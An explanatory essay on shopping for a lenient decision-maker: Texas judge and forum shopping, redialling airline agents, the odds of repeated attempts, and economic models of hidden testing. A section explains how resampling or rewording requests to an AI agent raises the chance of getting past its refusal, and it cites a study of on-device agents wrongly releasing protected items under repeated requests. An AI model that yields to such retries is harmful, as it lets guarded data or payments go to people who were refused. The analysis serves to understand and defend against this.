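# Shopping for a favorable decision-maker: courts, examiners, call centers and resampled AI agents

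## What it means to shop for a decision-maker

Shopping for a decision-maker means steering a request toward the decision-maker most likely to grant it, or asking again after a refusal until one says yes. It can happen wherever several people apply the same rule somewhat differently, as in courts, offices that examine applications, and call centers. Lawyers call it forum shopping when a party picks the court it expects to rule in its favor, and judge shopping when the party seeks a particular judge. *Where a Suit Can Proceed* (2024), a US Congressional Research Service briefing, defines both terms. An AI model that grants or refuses requests makes the practice available to anyone with access to it, because one person can submit the same request fifty times in an afternoon.

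The legal scholar Vladeck wrote in *18. The Growing Abuse of Single-Judge Divisions* that a single judge was then hearing every new civil case in the Amarillo division of the federal trial court for northern Texas. A plaintiff who filed there knew the judge in advance. The Texas Lawbook reported that Senator Charles Schumer counted seven suits that the Texas attorney general had brought against the Biden administration in that division.

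Suppose a licensing office refuses an applicant a permit. She resubmits the file unchanged, and a different examiner reviews it.

Greg Trosko, an office manager from Princeton, New Jersey, wanted to book an airline ticket with his frequent-flyer miles, but the phone agent said no. He politely ended the call and rang again, and the next agent said yes. Trosko told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that the worst thing that could happen was another no.

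### Choosing in advance and asking again

The judge, the examiner and the phone agent are all decision-makers because each grants or refuses requests. An AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to answer requests and act on them, is also a decision-maker. The Amarillo plaintiffs made a targeted choice, meaning that before any decision, they picked the decision-maker they expected to be most favorable. Trosko and the permit applicant made repeated draws, meaning that after being refused, they asked again to get another decision-maker or another answer. Filing several copies of a request at once and keeping the best result also counts as making repeated draws.

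A rule that stops people from choosing a particular decision-maker may not stop them from trying again until they get a favorable one. Courts mostly rely on random assignment to prevent such choice. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026), civil cases in Dallas are randomly assigned to ten judges, none of whom receives more than 12 percent of them. A plaintiff who prefers one of these judges has at most about a one-in-eight chance of getting that judge. Random assignment would not have stopped Trosko, who succeeded by redialing even though the airline's phone line assigned both of his agents.

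Under a finality rule, the first decision stands unless there is new matter or an appeal. Such a rule would have stopped him, but not the Amarillo plaintiffs, who want only one decision and have arranged for it to be favorable.

### Different people, different days

How much someone can gain by shopping for a decision-maker depends on how much answers vary and on the source of that variation. Leniency is the share of comparable requests that a decision-maker grants. It can differ from one decision-maker to another (between-person variation), and the same decision-maker may also answer the same request differently at different times (occasion variation).

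*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book on unwanted variation in professional judgment, gives examples of variation between decision-makers and within one. The outcome of a customer's complaint may depend on which employee handles it, and the same employee may decide differently in the morning and in the afternoon. The Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book illustrates the two kinds of variation with two judges who each sentence the same ten defendants. The gap between the judges' average sentences, which arises because one judge is tougher than the other, is "level noise". The variation in a single judge's sentences between a tired day and a rested one is "occasion noise".

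Occasion variation is harder to observe, since few officials see the same file twice without knowing it. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave each of 72 fingerprint examiners 25 pairs of prints that the same examiner had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1 percent of their decisions that two prints matched and 90.1 percent of their decisions that two prints did not. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite answer. The study shows that the same person can reach a different conclusion on identical material, but its percentages are a poor guide to permits or refunds, because fingerprint examiners have no applicant in front of them who wants a yes.

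Which remedy is useful to the permit office depends on whether decisions vary between examiners or from day to day. If one examiner is generous and the other strict, and each always gives the same answer to the same file, the office can make reapplying pointless by sending every repeat application back to the examiner who refused it. If the two are equally generous on average but each wavers from day to day over the same file, sending it back achieves very little, because the same examiner may decide differently on another day.

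### When it works

Shopping works only if decision-makers differ in at least one of these ways. If every agent at the airline would have refused Trosko's ticket on every call, he would have gotten ten refusals from ten calls.

Shopping also requires a way to choose a decision-maker or to repeat the request with another one. Choosing requires information about the options. The Congressional Research Service notes that plaintiffs look at existing precedents and sometimes at the perceived partisan lean of the judges. Repeating the request takes no research, and Trosko knew only that the second agent was not the first one.

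Trying another decision-maker makes sense only if the time and money it takes are worth less than the expected gain, which is roughly the value of a yes multiplied by the added chance of getting one. A few more minutes on hold can be worth it for a plane ticket, but a second lawsuit takes months and adds legal fees, so much more has to be at stake.

Finally, shopping by repetition works only if later decision-makers don't know about the earlier refusals, or don't act on them. On FlyerTalk, a forum where frequent flyers trade advice, CPRich (2015), in *a simple tip*, cautioned that some airlines make notes of every call, so the next agent may already know that the caller rang five minutes earlier. The travel blog post *American Agent Fixed a 204,000-Mile Award Mistake In 3 minutes*, on View from the Wing, advises readers never to argue with an agent, partly because later agents may then find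 a note on the booking not to help. The advice to hang up early is in effect advice to leave before there is a record. Keeping such notes is a small form of record linkage, which means joining records so that a decision-maker can see the same applicant's earlier attempts elsewhere.

A yes and a no have different effects in this process. Trosko stopped at the first yes. The earlier no lapsed, and nobody at the airline compared the two answers.

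### How an AI model comes to give two answers

Large language models, the models behind chat assistants, write their answers in tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one, about 3.5 English characters on average for the Claude models, according to the *Glossary* published by their maker, Anthropic. A University of New Mexico teaching page describes how a model produces an answer. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text, computes new probabilities, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This process is called sampling. Because a refusal written this way results from many weighted draws, the same request can get a different answer on another run.

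Temperature is the setting that controls how adventurous the draws are. The model first gives each candidate token a score, and the software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into percentages. A small divisor stretches the gaps between candidates and a large one squeezes them. Neo4j, a database company, works this through in its teaching material for a sentence with three possible next words:

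| Temperature | "spaceman" | "toy" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Temperature affects how likely each word is, but never the words' order from most to least likely. If the three choices were "refuse", "ask a supervisor" and "approve" instead, a shopper would get an approval about once in eleven tries at a temperature of 1, about once in sixty at 0.5, and between once in five and once in six at 2.

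Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a random choice early in that reasoning can affect everything after it, including the decision. The model contains no single number for the probability of approval, so estimating it requires asking many times and counting the approvals.

The operator, the company or agency that runs the AI agent, could make answers more uniform by setting the temperature to zero, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. The setting also isn't always available. The programming site Real Python reports that Anthropic's developer interface rejects any value other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the settings that can make a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on October 7, 2026, fail with an error. Even if a model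 were perfectly repeatable, people could still reword their requests, and each rewording would be a new input with new odds.

Resampling means giving a model the same request again to get a new, possibly different, output. It resembles Trosko's redial, except that he reached another person, while someone who resamples reaches the same model. This difference matters for the choice of remedy. The variation between resampled answers is all occasion variation, unless the operator has put several models or sets of instructions behind the same chat window.

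The other half of the explanation is that an AI agent keeps no memory of earlier sessions (a session is one conversation). According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, every answer comes from either the model's training or its context, which is the text in front of it at that moment. A refusal in yesterday's session did not change the trained model, and it does not appear in the text of today's session. Even within a single conversation, continuity depends on the developer's software. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that by default the interface keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with each new message. That program can leave out earlier turns or include replies that the model never wrote. A newer option, in beta, stores a conversation on Anthropic's servers, but the stored conversation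 expires five minutes after its last request and is not connected to any other conversation.

But forgetting is only the default. Some products let the model write notes in one conversation and insert them at the start of the next, a feature that Anthropic calls written memory. An operator could use the same mechanism to save a refusal to the customer's account and show it to the model when that customer returns, just as the airline agent sees the call notes on the screen.

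### The rules, and the honest second request

Institutions that want to limit shopping have six main rules to choose from:

- Random assignment gives each case to a decision-maker by lot, so that the applicant cannot choose.
- A finality rule makes the first decision stand unless there is new matter or an appeal.
- Precedent is a past decision that later decision-makers must follow, or see as a guide, in similar cases.
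- Record linkage shows a decision-maker the same applicant's earlier attempts elsewhere.
- Fees put a price on every attempt, so that fewer attempts are worth making.
- Appeal sends a disputed refusal to a higher decision-maker, who sees the first decision and the reasons for it.

Any of them can exist on paper but have little effect. The policymaking body of the US federal courts backs random assignment because it "deters judge-shopping", as its secretary is quoted saying in U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024). But Brookings observes that random assignment can be "a principle without an object" where only one judge sits. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas' *General Order 2025-03* (2025) provides for a "random draw" in Amarillo and three other divisions where one judge receives 100 percent of the cases. Precedent makes decisions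 more consistent among the courts it binds, but federal appeals courts in different regions sometimes read the same law differently, and a plaintiff who studies their precedents learns where to file.

People who ask twice, or who think about where to ask, are not always doing something wrong. Litigants routinely try to get the most favorable jury they can, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators see no clear line between accepted litigation strategy and the kind of forum shopping that warrants concern. The line is even less clear over the phone. The 204,000-mile mistake in the View from the Wing headline began with a booking glitch that affected a reader who had held elite status with American Airlines for ten years and had put an award ticket on hold. A later call to another agent fixed the mistake. That reader used the same technique as Trosko, and an airline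 that blocked second calls would have stopped both of them.

Where answers vary, some refusals are wrong, and asking again is the easiest way for an applicant to find out. Even Trosko may not know whether his second call got him a favor that the airline's rules didn't allow or corrected a mistake by the first agent. A rule making the first answer final would have left such a mistake in place.

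## The arithmetic of choosing and of trying again

A shopper's gain depends on how often decision-makers say yes and on how many of them the shopper can reach. Suppose an office has five examiners who grant 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent of comparable requests. If the office assigns files by lot, an applicant's chance is the average, 40 percent. If she can choose the most lenient examiner, her chance is 60 percent. The gain from choosing is the highest grant rate minus the average, here 20 percentage points. If all five examiners granted 40 percent, choosing among them would gain her nothing, even if each examiner's decisions varied from day to day.

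The real gain is usually smaller because she has to guess leniency from past decisions. An examiner who granted nine of the last ten requests may be generous or may have had a run of strong files, so choosing the examiner with the highest grant rate partly selects for luck.

For repeated draws, call the chance that one attempt succeeds p. If attempts are independent, so that one refusal doesn't change the chance of the next, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

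1 − (1 − p)^n.

An applicant who gets an examiner by lot at every attempt in the five-examiner office has a 40 percent chance with one attempt, 64 percent with two and 78 percent with three. Two attempts in complete ignorance of the examiners do slightly better than one visit to the most lenient of them. Small chances add up too, if attempts are cheap enough to make many of them:

| Chance per attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
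|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 40% | 64% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

### When cases differ

The table applies to a single request whose chance of success is known. An institution usually knows only the average chance across many requests, and putting that average into the formula gives too high a figure whenever the chances vary between requests.

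The approval rate for first requests doesn't show how much trying again helps. Suppose two offices each approve 10 percent of first requests. In one, every request has an independent 10 percent chance at each attempt, so 65 percent of requests are approved at least once in ten attempts. In the other, one request in ten is always approved and the rest never are, so ten attempts still get only 10 percent approved.

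In general, write p_u for the chance of request u and p̄ for the average of these chances. Then

average of [1 − (1 − p_u)^n] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^n.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. As p rises, the curve 1 − (1 − p)^n climbs steeply and then flattens, so raising p for a request that would probably succeed anyway adds little, while lowering it for a hard request takes away a lot. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the inequality to small AI models that guard a user's files and payments in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*. For one model that had just handled a similar item correctly, they put the chance of at least one wrongful release in ten requests at 43 percent if the same item came up each time, and at 97 percent if the ten items were different.

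Differences between decision-makers can instead help an applicant who can try another one after a refusal. Suppose one examiner would approve a particular file 10 percent of the time and a colleague would approve it 90 percent of the time. An applicant who can go to both succeeds 91 percent of the time, because both refuse in only 9 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.1). If each examiner had a 50 percent chance of approving the file, she would succeed only 75 percent of the time.

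If the office sends her back to whichever examiner refused her, her chance over two attempts with the 10 and 90 percent examiners drops from 91 to 59 percent. That is the average of her chances with the strict examiner (19 percent) and the generous one (99 percent). With the two 50 percent examiners, her chance stays at 75 percent because their answers vary only from day to day.

### When to stop

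Let V be the value of a yes to the applicant, p the chance that an attempt gets one, and c the money, time and trouble an attempt takes. Another attempt gains her pV on average, so it is worth making while pV is greater than c. What she has already spent doesn't affect this, because she can't get it back.

If p, V and c stay the same, the shopper faces the same decision after every refusal. An attempt costs c, wins V with probability p, and otherwise leaves her where she was. The value of being able to keep trying, W, is therefore pV + (1 − p)W − c, which simplifies to W = V − c/p. This is positive exactly when pV is greater than c. She needs 1/p attempts on average. If a ticket is worth $500 and each call has a 10 percent chance of success and takes $10 worth of time, she should expect to make ten calls and spend $100 worth of time. Even after twenty refusals, she should keep calling if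 she still believes the chance is 10 percent.

Most people stop well before that. *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) studies borrowers who go from bank to bank until one lends. It uses the same comparison, weighing the chance of success times the benefit against the cost, and gives several reasons why borrowers eventually stop applying. For example, a home buyer may lose the house while waiting for a loan, or a string of refusals may lead an applicant to conclude that her chances were never very good.

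A numerical example illustrates that last reason. Suppose an applicant doesn't know whether her file is strong, with an 80 percent chance of approval at each attempt, or weak, with a 10 percent chance. She thinks both are equally likely, so her chance at the first attempt is 45 percent. Weak files are refused much more often, so she should lower her estimate for the next attempt to 23 percent after one refusal, 13 percent after two and 11 percent after three. If an attempt costs a fifth of what approval is worth to her, she should stop after two refusals. If it costs less than a tenth, she should keep trying until she is approved, because even a weak file has a 10 percent chance each time.

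She should be more sparing when she files several copies at once, because she pays for every copy and can use only one approval. The nth copy helps only if all the others fail, so it adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to her chance of approval. If each copy has a 40 percent chance and costs a tenth of the prize, it is worth filing three copies but not a fourth.

### What repetition does to mistakes

The calculations so far count all approvals alike, but an institution also cares whether the applicant deserved one. Suppose there are equal numbers of deserving and undeserving requests, that on each attempt deserving requests pass 80 percent of the time and undeserving ones 10 percent, and that every refused applicant tries again until she succeeds or runs out of attempts.

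| Attempts allowed | Deserving approved | Undeserving approved | Deserving share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 2 | 96% | 19% | 83% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 27% | 79% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 65% | 61% |

Allowing five attempts cuts wrongful refusals from 200 in every thousand deserving applicants to fewer than one, but it quadruples wrongful approvals. Most of the corrections come from the second attempt, while later attempts keep adding wrongful approvals. Among a thousand applicants of each kind, the second attempt corrects 160 wrongful refusals and adds 90 wrongful approvals. The third corrects 32 and adds 81, and the fifth corrects about one and adds 66. Allowing one retry is therefore worthwhile unless a wrongful approval does nearly twice the harm of a wrongful refusal. Allowing a fifth attempt makes sense only if a wrongful refusal does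 about fifty times the harm of a wrongful approval.

The share of approvals that go to deserving applicants also depends on what proportion of applicants are deserving. If only one in ten is deserving, that share falls from 47 percent with one attempt to 21 percent with five.

These figures assume that both groups are equally persistent. If deserving applicants apply only once and undeserving ones try five times, the institution still refuses a fifth of deserving applicants, and the deserving share of approvals is 66 percent, lower than if everyone had persisted. An unwritten custom that a second call may work mostly helps the people who know about it. The figures also assume that attempts are independent, but a deserving applicant whose file contains a misleading document may get the same wrongful refusal five times.

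### What each rule changes

Each of the six rules against shopping acts on a different part of this arithmetic.

| Rule | What changes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The applicant gets the average leniency instead of the highest | Trying again |
| Finality rule | n becomes 1 | Choosing where to make the one attempt |
| Fees | c rises, so fewer attempts satisfy pV > c | Any attempt that is still worth its price |
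| Record linkage | Later chances depend on earlier refusals | Choosing where to go first |
| Precedent | The spread between decision-makers narrows, so the highest leniency moves toward the average | Trying again where answers vary from day to day |
| Appeal | A refused applicant gets one more decision, from someone who sees the first | Choosing where to start |

A finality rule keeps the deserving share of approvals at 89 percent in the example, but it leaves all 200 wrongful refusals per thousand deserving applicants in place. An appeal can correct most of them if the appeal body is more accurate than the first decision-maker. Suppose it reverses 80 percent of wrongful refusals and only 2 percent of correct ones. Then 96 percent of deserving applicants are eventually approved, as many as with a free second attempt, but the share of undeserving applicants approved is 12 percent instead of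 19.

Fees can separate the two groups without anyone looking at the files, if applicants know how strong their cases are. An attempt that costs a fifth of the prize is worth making with an 80 percent chance of success but not with a 10 percent chance. But V differs from person to person. The same fee won't stop an undeserving applicant to whom the permit is worth ten times as much, and it may stop a deserving one who can't afford it.

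The effect of record linkage depends on how the next decision-maker treats an earlier refusal. If she copies it, linkage amounts to a finality rule. If she treats it as evidence, she can combine it with her own reading of the file. In the example, when a file looks good to her, the applicant is deserving 89 percent of the time with no earlier refusals, 64 percent with one and 28 percent with two. If she approves whenever the applicant is more likely than not to be deserving, she would approve such a file after one refusal but not after two.

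If precedent worked perfectly, all decision-makers would apply the same test and reach the same result, so going elsewhere would be pointless. Shaffer calculated how inaccurate such a shared test could be and still do as well as separate ones. In his model, refused borrowers apply to one bank after another, and no bank knows about the earlier refusals. Each bank judges both good and bad borrowers correctly 90 percent of the time. With twenty banks, 88 percent of bad borrowers eventually get a loan. A shared test that is right only 53.2 percent of the time would lead to the same rate of loan losses.

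That comparison makes the shared test look better than it is, because the loss rate counts only loans that banks make. A test with 53 percent accuracy would also turn away 47 percent of good borrowers, nearly all of whom get a loan when banks decide separately. Shaffer therefore compared profits too, and found that the accuracy a shared test needs to match twenty separate ones depends on how much a mistake costs. At 10 percent interest, if one borrower in five is bad and bad borrowers repay half of what they owe, the shared test needs 53.5 percent accuracy. If one in ten is bad and they repay 80 percent, it needs 89.7 percent.

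In Shaffer's model, a new bank is also at a disadvantage because everyone whom the existing banks have refused can apply there, along with the usual customers. A new examiner or AI agent would face the same problem if people who had already been refused could bring their cases to it.

### When failed attempts stay hidden

A decision-maker who can't see earlier refusals can still reason about them. An applicant with a worse case has to visit more decision-makers, so his arrival at this one counts slightly against him. *Search with Adverse Selection* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2012) gives a formula for this when a buyer searches among sellers. The seller's odds that the buyer is one type rather than the other are the product of three ratios comparing the types: how common each is, how well the seller's impression fits it, and how many sellers it visits.

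In the example with five attempts, deserving applicants make 1.25 requests on average and undeserving ones make 4.1. Half of all applicants are deserving, but they make only 23 percent of the requests. A file that looks good multiplies the odds that the applicant is deserving by eight, because deserving applicants' files look good 80 percent of the time and undeserving applicants' files 10 percent. The formula therefore gives odds of 1 × 8 × (1.25/4.1), or about 2.4 to 1, which is the 71 percent in the table.

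Economists call this the winner's curse because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the decision-maker who finally says yes is often the one who misread the file. In the published version of their work, Lauermann and Wolinsky (2016) find that market prices can fail to reflect the truth even when searching costs little, and they attribute this to a strong form of the winner's curse.

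A decision-maker who wants to be 80 percent sure would therefore approve a good-looking file if everyone had one attempt and refuse the same file if everyone had five. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, studied an applicant who gathers evidence in private and shows only the part that helps him. In one of their examples, a girl tells her parents that Ann and Susan may go to the party. The parents can check that this is true, but they may reasonably suspect that she also asked other friends.

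In their model, the applicant's claim is as likely to be true as false, and he wants approval either way. He can run tests, each of which costs c and gives the right answer with a fixed probability greater than one half. He can hide a result but can't forge one, and he can't prove that he didn't run a test. The decision-maker sees only the results the applicant chooses to show.

Suppose an applicant's claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each test of it is right seven times out of eight. If approval is worth four times the cost of a test, he gives up after one failure, since a second test would probably fail too. A single favorable result then makes his claim 87.5 percent likely to be true. If approval is worth six times the cost, he runs a second test after a failure, and a favorable result makes the claim only 81 percent likely. If it is worth eight times the cost or more, he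 keeps testing until he succeeds, whether or not his claim is true, so a favorable result leaves the probability at 50 percent.

The decision-maker can protect herself by requiring more favorable results. If approval is worth six tests to the applicant and she requires two favorable results, he quits as soon as his first test fails, and a claim with two favorable results has a 95 percent probability of being true. She then approves 4 percent of false claims instead of 23 percent, but rejects 13 percent of true ones instead of 2 percent.

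The demand works because failures discourage the applicant. With each one, he has more reason to think that his claim is probably false and that success is still a long way off, and he gives up more often when the claim is false. Reaching the standard is therefore informative even though he hid every failure. Felgenhauer and Schulte show that the lowest standard that can persuade the decision-maker never falls, and may rise, as the applicant's stakes grow or his tests get cheaper. They use this to explain why a small environmental group can be more convincing than a large firm with the same evidence. If tests are free, no number of favorable results is enough. If the number of results he can present is limited, high stakes alone can make it impossible to convince her.

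When anyone can ask an AI agent again for almost nothing, the situation is close to the case of free tests. A third party then learns very little from an approval, unless the agent's answers to the same request hardly vary. For example, in the office where one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, an approval is as informative after fifty attempts as after one.

### Whether to bring the attempts into the open

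Models differ on whether a decision-maker is better off seeing every attempt. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017), the applicant also designs each test. When testing is private, he persuades the decision-maker less often than when it is public, and she gets better information.

Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, considers a company that tests its own product for a regulator with stricter safety standards. The regulator initially leans toward keeping the product on the market. If she sees every test, the company may stop testing early because further results could lead her to withdraw a product that the company still considers safe enough. If testing is hidden, the company keeps testing and discloses what it finds if the product proves unsafe even by its own standards. Both sides do better with hidden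 tests when their standards are far apart. When their standards are close, the company tests just as much either way, so hiding the tests only hurts the regulator.

Herresthal's argument for secrecy holds only if the applicant would rather hear the truth than win a bad case. It has little bearing on someone like Trosko, who wanted the ticket whatever the airline's rules were, so it is a weak objection to linking the records of people who ask for refunds or permits.

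Making every result public doesn't settle how strict a decision-maker should be, either. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) considers cases where all results are public, such as when a drug company pays for trials and a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. The company gives up when the results become bad enough. A regulator who can always ask for one more trial sets a high bar because she doesn't pay for the trials, and the high bar makes the company give up sooner, even on good drugs. If she can commit to a standard in advance, she does best to choose a lower one, and both sides gain. The article's example of such a commitment is the US Food and Drug Administration's power after 1962 to fix standards before research began.

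Henry and Ottaviani also compare these arrangements with one in which the company decides when to stop testing and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request. If research is free and nobody is in a hurry, there are no wrongful refusals but too many wrongful approvals, as in the table of repeated attempts. When research is costly enough, giving the company this control can be better for society than giving the regulator more power, because the company then abandons fewer good drugs. The case for strictness is therefore strongest when an attempt costs almost nothing.

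All of these models assume that the decision-maker knows what approval is worth to the applicant and what an attempt costs him, and that she adjusts her standard accordingly. A phone agent with a queue of callers knows neither. If she treats every caller in the five-attempt example as a first-time caller, she will believe that 89 percent of her approvals are right when only 71 percent are.

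## Court filings: choosing the forum and the judge

Some US federal courts have let plaintiffs choose their judge with near certainty. Court records are public, so researchers can count how many plaintiffs filed there for that reason.

A federal lawsuit begins in one of 94 district courts, the federal trial courts, which together have more than 600 judges. Venue rules often allow a suit to be filed in any of several districts, and the plaintiff picks one. The district's own rules then determine which judge gets the case. If those rules make the assignment predictable, the plaintiff can choose a judge by choosing where to file.

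### How an address selects a judge

Federal law lets each court divide cases among its judges through its own rules and orders. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024) report in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* that nearly all 94 districts use some form of random draw. But many districts have several divisions, and the draw usually includes only the judges in the division where the plaintiff filed, even if that division has only one judge. Small divisions give people in thinly populated areas a court near home, and some have a single judge only because another retired.

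A plaintiff still needs a legal ground for suing in a particular district. Someone who sues the federal government may generally do so in the district where she lives, and a state with several districts can choose among them. A patent holder must sue an American company in the state where it is incorporated or in a district where it has a regular and established place of business. A technology firm with an office in Austin can face a patent suit in Waco, 100 miles to the north, because the Western District of Texas covers both cities.

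The judge affects a case before anyone argues about the law. All federal trial judges follow the same national rules of procedure, but each can add standing orders that set deadlines and limit what the parties may demand from each other. Judges also differ in how readily they pause a case or send it to another court.

### Suits against federal policy in Texas

Early in Joe Biden's presidency, The New Republic's *Republicans Keep Turning to the Same Texas Judges to Block Biden’s Policies* counted 20 lawsuits by Texas attorney general Ken Paxton against the administration. Paxton had filed 13 of them in divisions with a single judge, and Donald Trump had appointed all of those judges. According to Vladeck, whom the article quotes, four of the Western District's seven divisions each had one judge who heard every case, and five of the Northern District's seven each had one who heard all or most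 cases.

Private plaintiffs also filed in Amarillo. *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness* (Shanor, 2023), a legal scholar's petition to the federal courts for a new rule, describes a group that incorporated in Amarillo shortly after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, then sued there over the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medication abortion. Amarillo's only judge, Matthew Kacsmaryk, had publicly criticized *Roe*. According to Vox's *Republicans will no longer get to handpick their judges when they sue*, he ruled against the approval, which had stood unchallenged for 20 years, but the Supreme Court blocked his decision. A Wisconsin firm also sued in Amarillo over a federal gun rule. In February 2021 the judge in Victoria, another small Texas division, ruled against Biden's 100-day halt to deportations.

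These filings show where lawyers expected to win, but not how much choosing the judge helped them. Other judges in the same district might have issued the same orders. The New Republic notes that Republican presidents had appointed all but two of the Northern District's 18 judges. Measuring how much one judge helps plaintiffs requires removing their certainty of getting him while leaving everything else unchanged, as a court did in patent law.

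### Patent suits: the Eastern District, then Waco

Before Waco, patent holders favored the Eastern District of Texas. According to a law-firm analysis on JD Supra, it received 28 percent of the country's patent suits before the Supreme Court tightened the venue rule in *TC Heartland* (2017), and 13 percent from June 2017 to September 2018. Many of the suits moved to Delaware, where many companies incorporate, and northern California, where many technology companies have their headquarters, and each one's share nearly doubled.

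Alan Albright, a patent litigator for nearly two decades, became a federal judge in September 2018 and set up his chambers in Waco, where he was the only district judge. In the year before he arrived, the whole Western District of Texas received 17 patent suits a quarter, and Waco received three. Over the next three years the district averaged about 140 a quarter, almost all of them Albright's. By 2021 he was handling 23 percent of all patent suits filed in the United States, according to Goodwin's *Chief Judge of Western District of Texas Changes Waco Patent Case Assignment* (2022). Lex Machina's *Is this the end for Judge Alan Albright’s dominance* lists 861 open patent cases on his docket in July 2022, while the next busiest judge in the district had 30.

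Albright's standard schedule aimed to bring a patent case to trial in about 18 months. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the patent office's tribunal, takes roughly as long to review a patent's validity, and it often declines to start a review if a trial will come first. A plaintiff in Waco therefore had a good chance of avoiding that review. Patent lawyers also believed that Albright rarely threw out patents for covering something unpatentable, such as an abstract idea, and that he rarely let defendants move their cases elsewhere.

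### What happened when Waco became a lottery

On July 25, 2022, Orlando Garcia, chief judge of the Western District of Texas, ordered the court to assign all new Waco patent suits at random among 12 judges across the district. Akin Gump's *New Patent Cases Filed in Waco Will Be Randomly Assigned* (2022) notes that the order didn't apply to suits filed in the district's other divisions. Two of the first four Waco suits assigned under the order went to Judge Alia Moses, who had not had a patent case in nearly 20 years on the bench.

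The order is a good natural experiment because it changed little else. The venue rule and the courthouse where plaintiffs filed stayed the same, so plaintiffs who had chosen Waco for reasons other than Albright had little reason to stop filing there.

Many of them did stop, but the number depends on what one counts. Ganglmair and colleagues followed monthly filings until October 2023 and compared them with those in other districts. Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize* compared the first half of 2022 with its last five months. The law firm Goodwin (2023) published counts for Waco alone.

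| Count | Source | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent suits a month in the Western District, minus follow-on suits after the order | Ganglmair and colleagues | 76 | 22 |
| All patent suits a month in the Western District | Bloomberg Law | 82 | 64 |
| All patent suits filed in Waco in August | Goodwin | 78 (2021) | 53 (2022) |
| Albright's share of Waco patent suits, minus follow-on suits | Ganglmair and colleagues | 100% | 11% |
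| Albright's share of all Waco patent suits | Goodwin | 97% (August 2021) | nearly 50% (first seven months) |

The first row shows a 71 percent drop and the second a 22 percent drop. Most of the difference comes from follow-on suits, which were not assigned by lottery. If a patent holder already had a case before Albright and then sued another company over the same patent, the new suit also went to Albright. RPX's *Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent Cases After Judge Reassignment* gives this as a main reason filings held up in 2022.

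Both figures are imperfect measures of how plaintiffs reacted. Ganglmair and colleagues identified follow-on suits only among those filed after the order, so their 76 includes such suits and their 22 doesn't, which exaggerates the fall. Bloomberg Law's figure understates it, because it includes suits that were still sure to reach Albright and stops after five months, when many of his old cases were still open and could draw new ones to him. The continuing suits are not evidence that plaintiffs had stopped caring about the judge, since many were follow-on suits, the only kind still sure to reach him.

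Few of the missing suits seem to have been filed elsewhere. Ganglmair and colleagues found no clear increase in filings in Austin, the Eastern District of Texas or the rest of the country. Waco's 76 suits a month had been more than a quarter of the national total. If all 54 missing suits a month had moved, filings elsewhere would have risen by about a quarter, which would be hard to miss. A smaller shift spread over dozens of courts could still be indistinguishable from normal variation.

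Plaintiffs sued in other districts after the Supreme Court narrowed the venue rule, but many apparently didn't sue at all after Garcia took away the certainty of getting Albright. The chance that a given patent holder would file another suit in Waco fell by 59 percent. Filings in the district by firms whose business is asserting patents rather than making products dropped by about 72 percent, much the same as among patent holders in general.

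Ganglmair and colleagues explain this with a model in which some suits are worth bringing only before the right judge. A patent holder who sues may win money, but she may also lose the patent, and with it whatever she could have earned from other companies. Her expected gain from going to trial is

A patent owner's expected gain from suing is (chance of winning × prize) − (chance of losing × chance that the court then cancels the patent × value of the patent) − legal costs.

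Suppose she has an even chance of winning $1 million, her legal costs are $250,000, and the patent is worth $3 million to her. If she loses, the chance of cancellation is one in eight before Albright and one in four before anyone else. Ganglmair and colleagues use these odds as an illustration, not as estimates. On average, she gains $62,500 from the suit before Albright and loses $125,000 before any other judge. With a one-in-ten chance of getting him, she would lose about $106,000, so she doesn't file. She can't use the suit to extract a settlement either, because the defendant can do the same sums and knows she won't go to trial.

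The model predicts that suits over valuable but weak patents should disappear from Waco first, and the data fit this prediction. The patent holders most likely to leave had patents that looked valuable, for example because many later patents cited them, but that showed signs of a less thorough examination by the patent office. Two of the three researchers acknowledge funding from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, which are often sued over patents. The researchers' monthly counts are easy to check against court records, but the claim that the missing suits were mostly weak deserves more caution because it depends on indirect signs of quality. An inventor with a sound patent might also give up if a slower court made the suit too expensive.

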